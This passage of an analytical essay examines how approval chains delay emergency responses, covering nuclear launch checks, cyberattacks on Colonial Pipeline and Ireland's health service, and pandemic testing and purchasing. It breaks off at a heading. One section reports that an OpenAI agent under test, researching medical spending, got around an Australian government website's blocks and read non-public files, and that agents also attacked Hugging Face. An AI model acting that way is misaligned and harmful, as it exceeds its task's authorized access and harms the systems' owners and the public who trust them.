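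Betts and Waxman also expect constitutional objections, since the rule would limit the president's powers as commander in chief. They reply that it would help ensure that officers carry out the president's valid commands. At present, an officer can stop an apparently irrational order only by disobeying it, without clear legal backing. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly improvised a similar check in 1974, as President Nixon faced impeachment, by telling military leaders to bring any emergency order to him or the secretary of state first. He had no legal authority to insist on this, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

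The attorney general's task could take longer than confirming the president's identity. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, Blair described a version in which the attorney general would certify that the attack was proportionate, that it distinguished between targets and that there was no adequate alternative. A lawyer who hadn't already studied the plan could hardly judge that in five minutes.

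A president can also dismiss both of these officials. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) proposes that the war room send a launch order only if two other high officials confirm it. It favours people in the presidential line of succession, such as the vice president and the Speaker of the House, whom the president cannot fire. On speed, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* argues that if the government trusts its system to transfer launch authority quickly after a president's death, it should trust the same system to let a few officials confirm an order.

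Succession is an imperfect comparison for confirmation by two named people, because it needs only one official and the system can move down the list until it finds someone. Confirmation fails if either person is out of reach. The comparison is closer if the next person in line may replace an official who does not answer, but a president might then wait until a more agreeable substitute is on duty.

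Members of Congress have sought a much slower check. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright proposed forbidding the president from using nuclear weapons without a declaration of war (Whitlark, 2019), and a more recent bill would require such a declaration before a nuclear first strike. Blair thought the bill a good step but pointed out that a war can last for years, and that once Congress had declared it, a president could order an ill-judged attack at any time without asking again.

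The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* proposes that lawyers and senior officials review each prepared strike option before a crisis, and that the secretary of defense approve it after consulting other departments. This would add no time to a launch and would give the attorney general a starting point for the certification. But the reviewers would approve a plan without knowing when a president might use it, and Blair thought an unjustified order was most likely to succeed if it called for a prepared option.

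## Can an escalation chain keep up with a cyber attacker?

Criminals who broke into computer networks in 2025 took about half an hour, on average, to move from the first machine to a second. But an intruder may be inside a network for days or weeks before anyone notices, and until then there is no response to approve. In the May 2021 attacks on an American pipeline and Ireland's health service, the defenders lost most of their time before they noticed the intruder.

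### Who has to agree

An escalation chain is the series of people who pass a security alert upwards until it reaches someone allowed to deal with it. In a large organization, an analyst takes a worrying alert to the shift lead, who takes it to the head of security. If the response would interrupt a service, the head of security asks the manager responsible for that service, known as the system owner. Lawyers join if the organization may have to report a breach, and executives join if the response could halt the organization's work.

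How far up the chain an alert has to go usually depends on how disruptive the response would be. An analyst can often disconnect a laptop without asking anyone. Isolating a server tends to require the system owner's approval, because other departments may rely on it, and shutting down a whole network tends to require an executive's approval. Notifying the authorities disrupts nothing, but lawyers and executives often want to review the wording first because a notice can start an investigation.

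An escalation chain is a form of serial approval, but not all the time an alert spends in it is authorization delay. A shift lead may know more than the analyst and may still be working out whether the alarm is real. An incident log that records only the times of the alert and the response doesn't show how much of the time between them went to investigation and how much to authorization.

### The attacker's clock

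Three measures describe how fast intruders move. Security companies publish all of them, using their own customers' cases.

| Measure | From | To | 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First entry | Spread to another system | 29 minutes (average) | About 48 minutes in 2024 |
| Hand-off time | First group's entry | Second group's access | 22 seconds (median) | More than 8 hours in 2022 |
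| Dwell time | First entry | Detection | 14 days (median) | 11 days in the previous report |

The breakout figure comes from CrowdStrike (2026) and covers criminal groups only. The fastest group took 27 seconds, so only software that already had permission to act could respond in time. Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as an intruder enters, the intruder needs exactly 29 minutes to spread, and each approver takes 20 minutes on average, as in the earlier table of approval rules. Approval would come too late 23% of the time with one approver, 14% with any two of three, and 82% with three in series.

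These assumptions are partly pessimistic, because the average breakout time leaves out intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine. CrowdStrike also sells protection against fast attackers, which gives it a reason to stress speed. But alarms rarely sound at the moment of entry, so the assumptions are optimistic about when defenders can start to respond.

The hand-off figure is the more startling of the two but is less relevant to approvals. Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may steal data or install ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so a transfer that used to take hours to arrange now needs little arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are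 handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, hand-offs of any speed appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company.

Google Cloud (2026) goes too far in telling public agencies that the 22-second hand-off makes "traditional, human-speed triage obsolete", because the second group still has to explore the network and do its damage after the hand-off. The fast hand-off does affect which alerts can safely wait. A minor infection that could once be left until the afternoon may now belong to a ransomware group from the start, so an analyst who sorts alerts by apparent seriousness may leave the dangerous one until last.

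Other intruders work slowly. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who get hired as IT workers. If a spy has been reading an agency's email for 14 days, waiting another hour for a signature lengthens the exposure by about 0.3%.

None of the three measures includes the time defenders spend waiting for permission, so evidence of that delay has to come from records of particular attacks.

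### The supervisor who stopped a pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that staff began shutting the pipeline down at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021).

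The supervisor did not need permission, because everyone at Colonial may stop work they believe to be unsafe. The company did not design this broad form of pre-delegation for cyber attacks. Blount's example of a hazard was an extension cord that somebody might trip over. The supervisor used the same authority to shut down the pipeline, which, as far as Blount knew, had happened only once before, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000.

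Even so, about 55 minutes passed between the note and the start of the shutdown, nearly twice the average breakout time in 2025. Blount did not say how much of this time was spent telling the supervisor, deciding, and preparing to stop the line. In the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), he also spoke of "my decision and the employees' decision", so someone may have consulted him first. The authorization delay could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 55 minutes, but it was probably short because the supervisor did not need anyone's consent.

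Stopping the line could protect only what the attackers had not yet reached. They had first logged in on 29 April, eight days before the shutdown, according to Mandiant testimony described by Utility Dive. They had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before locking the office systems. The supervisor ordered the shutdown to keep them out of the separate network that controls the pipeline. A month later, investigators had found no evidence that they had entered it.

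In hindsight, the shutdown may have been unnecessary. Employees stopped the line in 15 minutes but could not begin returning the whole line to service until Wednesday evening, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel. Blount would have approved the shutdown as a second approver, since he told the senators that a 1% chance of attackers in the control network justified stopping. A more sceptical approver would have needed to know where the attackers were, and the company probably did not know that for days. An extra hour of discussion at 5 a.m. would have delayed the decision without revealing where they were.

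The company took longer to decide about the ransom. Its response plan did not cover ransoms, and the decision was Blount's. He consulted lawyers and Mandiant and decided that evening to negotiate, and Colonial paid $4.4 million the next day. People involved in the negotiations repeatedly checked that the criminals were not under US sanctions, because paying a sanctioned group could have broken federal law. That check was worth some delay, since a company cannot count on recovering a ransom. The Justice Department did recover 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial paid.

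### Ireland's week of warnings

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, had far more warning. The HSE commissioned an independent review from PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which traced the attack to 18 March 2021, when an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. The attackers launched the Conti ransomware 57 days later, at about 1 a.m. on 14 May.

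| Date | Warning | What the HSE did |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two tools common among ransomware groups on the first infected computer | Opened no investigation; the software was set to monitor, so it blocked nothing |
| 7 May | The software detects one of the tools on six servers | Did not notice until its security supplier raised the alerts on 12 and 13 May |
| 12 May | The supplier asks for a full scan of two servers | Ran the scan the same day |
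| 12 May, evening | A hospital reports suspicious activity coming from the HSE | Concluded the next day that the hospital was the source |
| 13 May | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | Security staff asked the server team to restart servers |

PwC calls the hospital "Hospital A", but the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies it as Beaumont Hospital in Dublin.

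PwC describes nobody who understood the danger and was waiting for consent to act, which suggests that missing authority was not the main problem. Staff ran the scan on the day the supplier asked for it, so they could act when they knew what to do. The request for a restart suggests that they thought they were dealing with a fault. If they had been free to disconnect anything on 13 May, they might well have cut off Beaumont, which they blamed for the attack, and left their own infected servers running.

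Two hospitals provide a better test, because they had similar freedom to act, though only one got good advice. Beaumont and another that PwC calls Hospital C were both voluntary hospitals, legally separate from the HSE, and both spotted the intruders. Beaumont hired incident-response specialists, reset 4,500 passwords and kept the ransomware out. Hospital C asked its security supplier, which said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. The hospital investigated no further, and the ransomware struck it on 14 May.

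PwC also blames a lack of expertise, and the lack of any procedure for responding to a cyber incident. The HSE had about 15 full-time security posts, two of them filled by students, for more than 70,000 devices. PwC thought the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded as Beaumont did. The HSE had roughly a day after Beaumont's message, which was enough time for even a slow escalation chain.

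Authority mattered more in the years before the attack. No one person was responsible for cybersecurity, and the interim chief information officer had little power over the hospitals that shared the network. One interviewee described asking for new security tools as a "war of attrition". Those slow or missing approvals helped create the shortage of skills and equipment. But during the week of the attack, faster approval would have changed little unless somebody had first recognized what was happening.

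Once the ransomware was running, the HSE's technical staff decided quickly.

| Stage | Colonial, 7 May 2021 | HSE, 14 May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the ransomware | Start time not given | 110 minutes |
| Confirming the attack and deciding | Within the 55 minutes before shutdown | 140 minutes |
| Carrying out the shutdown | 15 minutes | Up to 4 hours 50 minutes |

The 140 minutes began with the first reports from hospitals at 2:50 a.m. Staff took 106 minutes to find encrypted servers in the data centre and another five to declare a critical incident. Network specialists held their first call 29 minutes later, at 5:10, and decided during it to disconnect the national health network. The chief executive told the board at about 6:00, after that decision. Any wait for permission must therefore have fallen mostly within those 29 minutes, some of which were presumably spent waking people.

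The central order to switch everything off then left hospitals waiting for instructions, because nobody had settled which decisions they could take locally. Instead of waiting, Hospital B hired outside experts, who reported that its systems were unaffected, and it resumed critical radiotherapy within the first week. PwC praises this as an example of local decision-making, but its own timeline lists Hospital B among those where the attackers ran the ransomware. The hospital may have been right about the systems it restarted, but a mistake could have put the rest of the network at risk again, which is the argument for requiring hospitals to get approval first.

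### Permission from another agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect the networks of US civilian agencies. It used to need an agency's agreement before searching that agency's systems for intruders. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021, lets CISA hunt for threats on those systems without advance notice or the agency's authorization. An agency can therefore no longer delay a search by withholding consent, or refuse it. CISA still needs access to the systems, usable logs and enough staff. There appear to be no public figures on how long agencies took to consent before the change.

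Private companies can still decline CISA's help. After the attack on Colonial, CISA joined a call with the company just after noon, about seven hours after the employee found the ransom note. Most of that delay had little to do with consent. Colonial had phoned the FBI within hours, and the FBI offered to bring in CISA and its own specialists in California, where it was still early morning. CISA's acting director told senators he did not think Colonial would have called his agency if the FBI had not brought it in, but Blount insisted that it would have.

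Attacking someone else's network requires a different kind of permission. In 2012, President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 required several departments to review proposed offensive operations, and the president had to approve any likely to have significant consequences. A department head could act without this approval against an imminent threat or ongoing attack if there was no time to reach the president. In 2018, President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allows the president to delegate defined powers to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive operations.

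The later rule should be faster, since the defense secretary can approve an operation within those powers without returning to the White House. The time saved is unknown because the memorandum is classified and neither administration appears to have published how long operations waited. The departments that reviewed operations could warn of risks that military planners may not know about. An attack on a foreign server can expose an intelligence agency that was secretly watching it, or disrupt an ally's systems.

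### Eighty-four days to an email

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent got around the site's blocks and read non-public files. The government learned of the breach in September. The table uses Australian dates, except for the breach, which happened on 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia.

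| Interval | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m., to 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35.5 hours | OpenAI's email lay unread |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked the report and then told the national cyber centre |
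| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Word reached the prime minister's office |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its models' past behaviour after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of test and training runs, so most of the delay in the first 55 days came from failing to detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, according to emails and messages tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

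The next 29 days are harder to explain. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, came closest to giving a reason when he apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which suggests that OpenAI had been waiting to complete its findings. Australia's prime minister said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had acknowledged that its protocols were not good enough.

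Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* points to another possible factor, a "Slow Track" that OpenAI uses for incidents affecting third parties. OpenAI published that framework on 16 September, six days after the email, and it covers when the company tells the public. It could explain why OpenAI's first public reports left out the breach, but not why the victim had to wait.

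Lawyers or executives may also have delayed the email, as they often do in an escalation chain, but no public evidence shows that anyone was waiting for their approval. The 29 days are therefore best described as a notification delay, most likely caused by incomplete findings.

The delay seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But for a month after OpenAI learned that the server would carry out an outsider's instructions without a password, the people who could repair it didn't know. Another intruder could have found the same weakness in that time.

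OpenAI says it will now notify affected organizations immediately. The government's part of the delay occurred because OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia had also been slow to report its own breaches. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had known about 117 of 165 breaches for at least 50 days before reporting them to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25.

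## What did approvals cost in pandemic purchasing, and what did skipping them cost?

An epidemic grows over days, whereas an intruder in a computer network may need only minutes, so governments buying for a pandemic have time for some approvals, though seldom for all their usual ones. In 2020 American regulators began letting laboratories use new coronavirus tests before the regulators had reviewed them, and British officials spent billions of pounds on protective equipment without competition. The European Union instead added approvers, because its 27 governments decided to buy vaccines together.

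### Permission to test in the United States

In normal times, an American hospital or university laboratory could develop its own test and use it on patients without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which claimed authority over such tests but rarely enforced it. On 4 February 2020, the health secretary declared that the coronavirus justified emergency use authorizations, which let the FDA clear unapproved products quickly. The FDA held that any laboratory running its own coronavirus test now needed one of these authorizations, so the declaration led to an approval step that laboratories did not ordinarily go through.

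The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day, and the CDC sent kits to state public health laboratories. Many of the laboratories could not get the kit to work because it gave positive reactions in samples that contained no virus.

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | The FDA authorizes the CDC's test; other laboratories need their own authorization |
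| About 8 February | State laboratories start reporting that the kit fails |
| 12 February | The CDC acknowledges the problem publicly |
| 24 February | The state laboratories' association asks the FDA to let members use their own tests |
| 26 February | Officials let laboratories use the kit without its most troublesome component |
| 29 February | The FDA lets certified laboratories start testing before it approves their tests |

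The faulty kit held state laboratories back for about 18 days, which overlapped with the 25 days the authorization rule was in force. For these laboratories, the rule mattered mainly because the kit had failed. They had little reason to develop their own test while they expected a working kit from the CDC. After 12 February they needed a replacement, and for 17 days they could not use one without the FDA's permission. The CDC had not sent kits to hospital and university laboratories, so the rule would have stopped them even if the kit had worked.

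Few of these laboratories had a test ready at the start of February. The University of Washington's virology laboratory emailed its application around 20 February, then learned that it also had to post a copy. It began testing patients on 2 March, so it lost roughly a week and a half. Nobody knows how many other laboratories would have had a working test by then if they had been allowed to use one. Until it relaxed its advice on 27 February, the CDC was also telling doctors to test hardly anyone without a link to China or a known case. If undetected infections doubled every five days, they grew about tenfold in 17 days. Testing alone does not stop infections, so earlier permission could have prevented only part of that growth.

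Under the new policy, a certified laboratory could begin testing once it had checked its own test and told the FDA. It then had 15 business days to apply for authorization. Leaving authorization until after testing had begun let some poor work through. The FDA later reported design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories, though a flawed application does not mean that patients received wrong results.

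A looser policy for antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, went worse. From 16 March, companies could sell these tests after notifying the FDA and didn't have to apply for authorization afterwards. Unreliable tests spread through the market, and on 4 May the FDA started requiring applications again.

Prior approval also failed to prevent the CDC from shipping faulty test kits. The FDA had authorized the test based on the CDC's data, without examining the kits. The health department's inspector general later blamed the failure on weak internal controls at the CDC. Checking the finished kits would have been worth a delay of a few days.

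### Buying vaccines for 27 countries

The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) dates the EU's start to 18 June 2020, when the EU set up a steering board with one representative from each member state. That was 62 days after Britain launched its vaccine taskforce and 34 days after the United States announced Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme.

| | UK | US | EU |
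|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing body launched | 17 April | 15 May | 18 June |
| First Pfizer/BioNTech deal | Announced in July | Announced in July | Signed in November |
| Regulator backs the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine | 2 December | 11 December | 21 December |

For each European contract, the steering board first agreed to open talks with a manufacturer. Negotiators from the European Commission and two of seven chosen member states then settled the price, volume, liability and delivery terms in a non-binding document. If the board was satisfied, the Commission issued a formal call for tenders and gave the manufacturer ten days to reply. A committee of five to 23 people evaluated the reply, the negotiators finished the contract, and the board validated it before the Commission signed.

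The tender stage is the easiest to criticize because, for the first nine contracts, the auditors found that it added nothing to the main terms the two sides had already agreed. The ten days it took were therefore almost entirely delay, although the EU's financial rules required the procedure.

Bringing in more countries probably delayed the contract. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had been negotiating as a group, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. The Commission took over the agreement five days later and signed a contract for the same number on 27 August. The 75 days between the announcement and the signature are an upper limit on the delay from involving the other 23 countries, since the four would also have needed time to turn their deal into a full contract.

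Some of the waiting did no harm. In May 2021 the EU signed its largest contract, for 900 million Pfizer/BioNTech doses with an option for 900 million more. This was 40 days after the steering board agreed to launch a tender, but the doses were not due for delivery until 2022 and 2023.

The British and American routes had fewer stages. Britain simplified its procedures for proposing and approving investments and gave the work to a taskforce of up to 200 people from the civil service, the army, industry and universities. The United States mostly used flexible agreements that officials could award quickly. It also placed officials in manufacturers' plants under five of its six agreements and gave manufacturers' orders for raw materials priority over other customers' orders.

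### Late signatures and missing doses

The EU vaccinated more slowly than Britain and the United States in the first half of 2021. The largest early shortage came from missed deliveries rather than late contracts. AstraZeneca delivered 30 million of the 120 million doses planned in its contract for the first quarter. By the end of June, it and Janssen had each delivered only a third of the agreed volume.

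AstraZeneca's published contract with Britain is dated 28 August 2020, one day after the EU's, but the terms differed. Four of Britain's first five contracts promised it priority, while none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements explicitly promised the EU priority. In June 2021 a Brussels court found that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached its EU contract by not supplying the EU from factories in Oxford and the Netherlands, which gave Britain priority.

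AstraZeneca's chief executive argued that Britain had in effect agreed its deal three months before the EU and so had longer to fix production problems. The Commission was blaming his company, which gave him a motive to say this, but the argument has some force. The European Court of Auditors found that manufacturers increased production capacity largely through commercial decisions made in response to contracts, so an earlier European commitment would probably have produced some doses earlier. The 62-day gap in starting dates roughly indicates how much time was at stake.

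Even the Pfizer/BioNTech contract came in time for the first injections. The EU signed it in November, about a month before its medicines regulator recommended the vaccine. But Britain and the United States had announced their orders in July, so the EU may have had a worse place in the queue for the following months.

The many approvers did little to prevent the production failures. Board members were not required to have any particular expertise, and the negotiators did not examine manufacturers' supply networks before agreeing the main terms. All six companies that won contracts in 2020 received at least half marks on every tender criterion, and their marks had little relation to how well they later delivered. The earlier condition for adding an approver includes the share of bad actions the approver stops, and here that share was close to zero for production, which mattered most.

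Price was the first of the EU's three main reasons for accepting a slower process. The EU agreed to pay an average of about €15 a dose, Britain about £10 and the United States about $17. These averages cover different mixtures of vaccines and delivery years, so they cannot show whether hard bargaining lowered prices. If it saved €1 on each of the 2.4 billion doses that the EU had firmly contracted by the end of 2021, the total saving was €2.4 billion, or about 1% of what the EU's economy produces in a week. If bargaining also delayed vaccination enough to reduce output by more than that, the loss outweighed the saving, even without counting deaths.

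Manufacturers wanted the immunity from lawsuits that they had in the United States. The EU negotiators' one fixed condition was that people harmed by a vaccine could still sue, but they conceded that in most cases the member state would pay the compensation and the company's legal costs. The auditors do not say how many days the argument took.

Equal access is the most persuasive reason. Without the joint purchase, the four countries with a deal might have received vaccines sooner, while smaller ones looked for their own suppliers after larger buyers had already entered the market. The extra approvers may have delayed vaccines for Germany but sped them up for Malta.

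### Eight teams and a queue in Britain

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on purchasing on 14 July 2026. In *Module 5 Report*, Hallett (2026) describes how the British government dropped competition for protective equipment contracts and then created a slow chain of approvals.

A competitive tender normally takes at least 40 to 65 days. In an extreme emergency, a public body may choose a supplier without competition, which is called a direct award. Direct awards made up an estimated 7% of British public contracts in 2019, but the health department used them for all of its roughly 400 pandemic contracts for protective equipment. Each direct award avoided a wait of at least 40 days. Prices were rising daily, and waiting that long would have lost most of the goods to other governments.

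The department didn't save the full 40 days, because an offer then had to pass through eight teams in series, and even good offers took weeks. A manager wrote at the time that officials had "designed the least efficient process possible", and Hallett concludes that working on several stages at once would probably have been better. Officials generally stopped considering an offer credible after two weeks, because the market had moved on, so a slow approval could have the same effect as a refusal. British officials in China usually had to wait for approval from London before buying, and lost goods to other countries while they waited.

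Offers spent much of the wait in a queue. Cabinet Office officials had warned on 23 March against a public appeal for equipment unless a system for sorting the offers was in place, but ministers went ahead. About 25,000 offers arrived in some 15 weeks. On one day in May, more than 9,000 were awaiting or undergoing assessment, and three were about to become contracts. The team checking British suppliers' finances and reliability could at first complete about 20 checks a day. At that rate, it would have needed 150 days to check every offer that arrived in the online portal's first week.

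Final approval was quick by comparison. Either of two finance directors could approve a contract under £100 million, and a more senior official approved larger ones. They handled four offers a day on average and sometimes 11, each with up to a dozen documents. At 11 a day, someone working ten hours had less than an hour for each offer.

### The priority lane

Companies with contacts in government often wrote to ministers and members of parliament, who kept asking officials for updates, instead of using the portal. In March 2020 officials gave these offers a separate mailbox and team, known as the High Priority Lane or VIP lane, which ran until May.

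Referred suppliers in the lane still went through all eight steps, but they could skip much of the queue and faced easier criteria at the first sorting. Officials aimed to contact them within 24 hours and gave each a caseworker who could help improve an incomplete offer.

| | Priority lane | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers making offers | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers awarded contracts | 54 (12.6%) | 160 (1.1%) |
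| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
| Contracts made directly with manufacturers | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a confirmed quality problem | 21 (18%) | 19 (7%) |

Referred suppliers were about 12 times as likely to win a contract. Officials who worked on the lane said its offers were larger and better, which would explain some of the difference, but later evidence is hard to reconcile with their account. Knight reports in *Covid PPE frenzy squandered almost £10billion of taxpayers' money, damning inquiry finds* that more than half of the lane's contracts had performance problems, compared with 39% of other contracts. The lane's average prices were also higher, although the data do not account for differences in specification or date.

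Officials evidently learned little about the goods from a referral, since nearly two-thirds of the referrers had made no checks on the supplier. The lane also delayed other offers because it used some of the most experienced buyers. According to an internal update in April, it was obstructing more promising manufacturers.

One of the larger direct awards shows what the checks could miss. In April 2020 the department agreed to pay Ayanda Capital £252.5 million for masks. An adviser to the company had sat on a government trade board, and a trade official vouched for him. The company declared no conflict of interest, which was truthful because the form asked only about links to the health department and its agencies. The health service did not use 50 million of the company's masks because they had ear loops instead of head loops and might not fit tightly enough.

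In 2022 the High Court ruled the lane unlawful because it treated suppliers unequally. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary of its findings, *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE*, says the lane must not be repeated, though the inquiry found no corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions on contracts.

### Where the £9.9 billion went

Governments across the UK spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion. The health department classed 3.86 billion items as unfit to send to users. That is about 10% of the 38.2 billion items that it and the health service's central buyer ordered between March and June 2020, or 19% of the department's own orders if all the unfit items came from them. Fraud cost an estimated £256 million, of which the department had recovered about a quarter by December 2024.

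Hallett describes almost £10 billion as wasted. The department's 2020–21 accounts show that the first £8.7 billion of the write-offs included several kinds of loss.

| Reason for the write-off | £ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Market price fell below the price paid | 4.7 | 54% |
| Unsuitable for health and social care, perhaps usable elsewhere | 2.6 | 30% |
| More than anyone would need | 0.75 | 9% |
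| Unusable, for example because of defects | 0.67 | 8% |

So more than half of the loss came from buying in a seller's market. Paying April 2020 prices for a mask that a hospital needed that month was not a waste. But the accounts record a fall in price only for equipment still in stock. If the department had bought only what hospitals used while prices were high, it would have had little left to mark down, so part of the £4.7 billion is also the cost of buying too much.

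The buyers bought too much because nobody in central government knew how much equipment English hospitals held or used. They assumed that the hospitals held none and worked from modelled demand until May 2020, and the modellers chose high estimates. Four purchasing teams each bought as much as they could, and two of them sometimes bid against each other. Hallett accepts that too much equipment was better than too little, but thinks better data would have reduced the surplus.

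Another approver would have had the same gap in the records, as the Treasury did. In March 2020 the office of its chief secretary, Stephen Barclay, was deeply uncomfortable about a $20 million order that seemed to have had little safety checking. But the health department said that only two weeks of stock remained, and the Treasury approved the order because it could hardly refuse without knowing how much was in the warehouse.

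Refusing approval after the money was spent was easier than refusing it beforehand, but had less effect. In the winter of 2020–21 the Treasury rejected requests for retrospective approval of spending that included £13 billion for protective equipment. The refusal created irregularities in the department's accounts but could not undo the purchases.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also made direct awards but had no priority lane, so their losses help test whether direct awards caused the waste. Their reported write-offs total about £36 million. Scaled up to England's population, that would be roughly £200 million, a fiftieth of the £9.9 billion the UK government wrote off. The true gap may be smaller, because Hallett warns that the four nations kept their data differently, and the UK government bought on a far larger scale. Even so, it seems very unlikely that dropping competition alone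 caused a loss that large.

The case for an extra check is strongest for the £3.3 billion of unsuitable and unusable goods. English buyers generally could not inspect equipment until it reached Britain, and the department did not finish resolving the doubtful contracts until June 2023. In Wales, a laboratory checked that goods met the regulations before buyers awarded a contract, and suppliers had to answer its questions within 24 hours. Sorting the offers in Wales sometimes took up to ten days, mostly because there were too many. The Welsh buyers later terminated two of the 35 contracts they signed.

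## How much of these delays can be blamed on approval itself?

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland provided a rough test of whether direct awards caused the British government's losses on protective equipment. Most of the other emergencies described so far have no such comparison, and the evidence about them comes mainly from inquiries. Their findings vary widely. Waiting for permission took up most of the afternoon on 6 January, but little of the time it took to get buses to New Orleans. Inquiries can establish what happened in one emergency, but they are a poor guide to how much delay approval rules usually cause. Controlled comparisons are a better guide, but nearly all of them come from ordinary purchasing or emergency medicine.

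### What inquiries leave out

Governments order inquiries when something has gone badly wrong. If the Pentagon had sent the Guard to the Capitol within ten minutes, no committee would have studied how it gave permission. Suppose an agency decides 200 emergency requests a year, 190 in ten minutes each and ten in three hours each. The average wait is 18.5 minutes. If inquiries examine only the three-hour cases, their readers will think the average is almost ten times as long as it is.

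The same selection hides the mistakes that approvers prevent. When a supervisor refuses to order a needless evacuation, there is no disaster to explain, so usually nobody writes a report. Selection can also make approval look better than it is. Investigators studied Hawaii's false missile alert because one employee had sent it alone, and we cannot tell from their findings how many correct alerts a second officer would have delayed.

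Inquiries also judge with hindsight. Suppose officials receive ten alarming reports that look alike, and only one turns out to be true. Spending an hour checking each may be sensible if acting on the nine false ones would do more harm than responding an hour late to the true one. An inquiry looks only at the true one, where the delay only did harm. The Pentagon's caution on 6 January is likewise easier to condemn in hindsight.

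Finally, witnesses and investigators often attribute the whole wait to approval. After Katrina, some witnesses blamed slow approval for delaying a flight of rescue teams, but the flight had nowhere suitable to land. The waits in the FEMA tracker include weeks in which nobody yet needed the money.

### The same three hours, with and without a cost

Suppose a town needs water, the official takes three hours to approve the delivery, and the trucks take four hours to arrive.

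| | Trucks leave when the town asks | Trucks leave after permission |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | After 3 hours | After 3 hours |
| Arrival | After 4 hours | After 7 hours |
| Arrival if permission were instant | After 4 hours | After 4 hours |
| Authorization delay | None | 3 hours |

Cutting the official's time from three hours to one would save two hours if the trucks wait for permission, but nothing if they leave at once. Letting them leave before approval would save all three hours even if the official worked no faster, though a refusal would then mean a wasted trip.

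Hospitals face a similar choice with heart attacks. Cardiologists reopen the blocked artery in a special laboratory, which takes time to prepare. According to *Narrative review*, a survey of ways to speed up this treatment, hospitals that prepared the patient and the laboratory at the same time were significantly faster than those that did one after the other. In one study it cites, alerting the laboratory before the patient arrived saved 20 minutes on average.

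### The price of a week

The harm done by each hour of delay is a separate question from what caused the delay. England's first coronavirus lockdown began on 23 March 2020. According to evidence cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, starting it a week earlier would have reduced deaths up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

These figures imply about 48,000 deaths in total. If each day of delay raised the total by the same percentage, starting one day earlier would have prevented about 4,300 deaths, and starting an hour earlier about 190. If ministers had spent three hours waiting for a signature on a finished plan, that wait would have caused roughly 560 deaths. These estimates are uncertain because they come from modelling.

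None of this shows that approval rules caused the week's delay. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames a "lack of urgency", and says it had become clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* adds that the health department had given misleading assurances, and that by the time the government first considered a mandatory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one. These are failures to recognize the danger and decide what to do about it. Approval can only delay a plan that someone has already proposed, so the 23,000 deaths are not an estimate of how many people died because of waiting for approval.

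### An experiment in Pakistan

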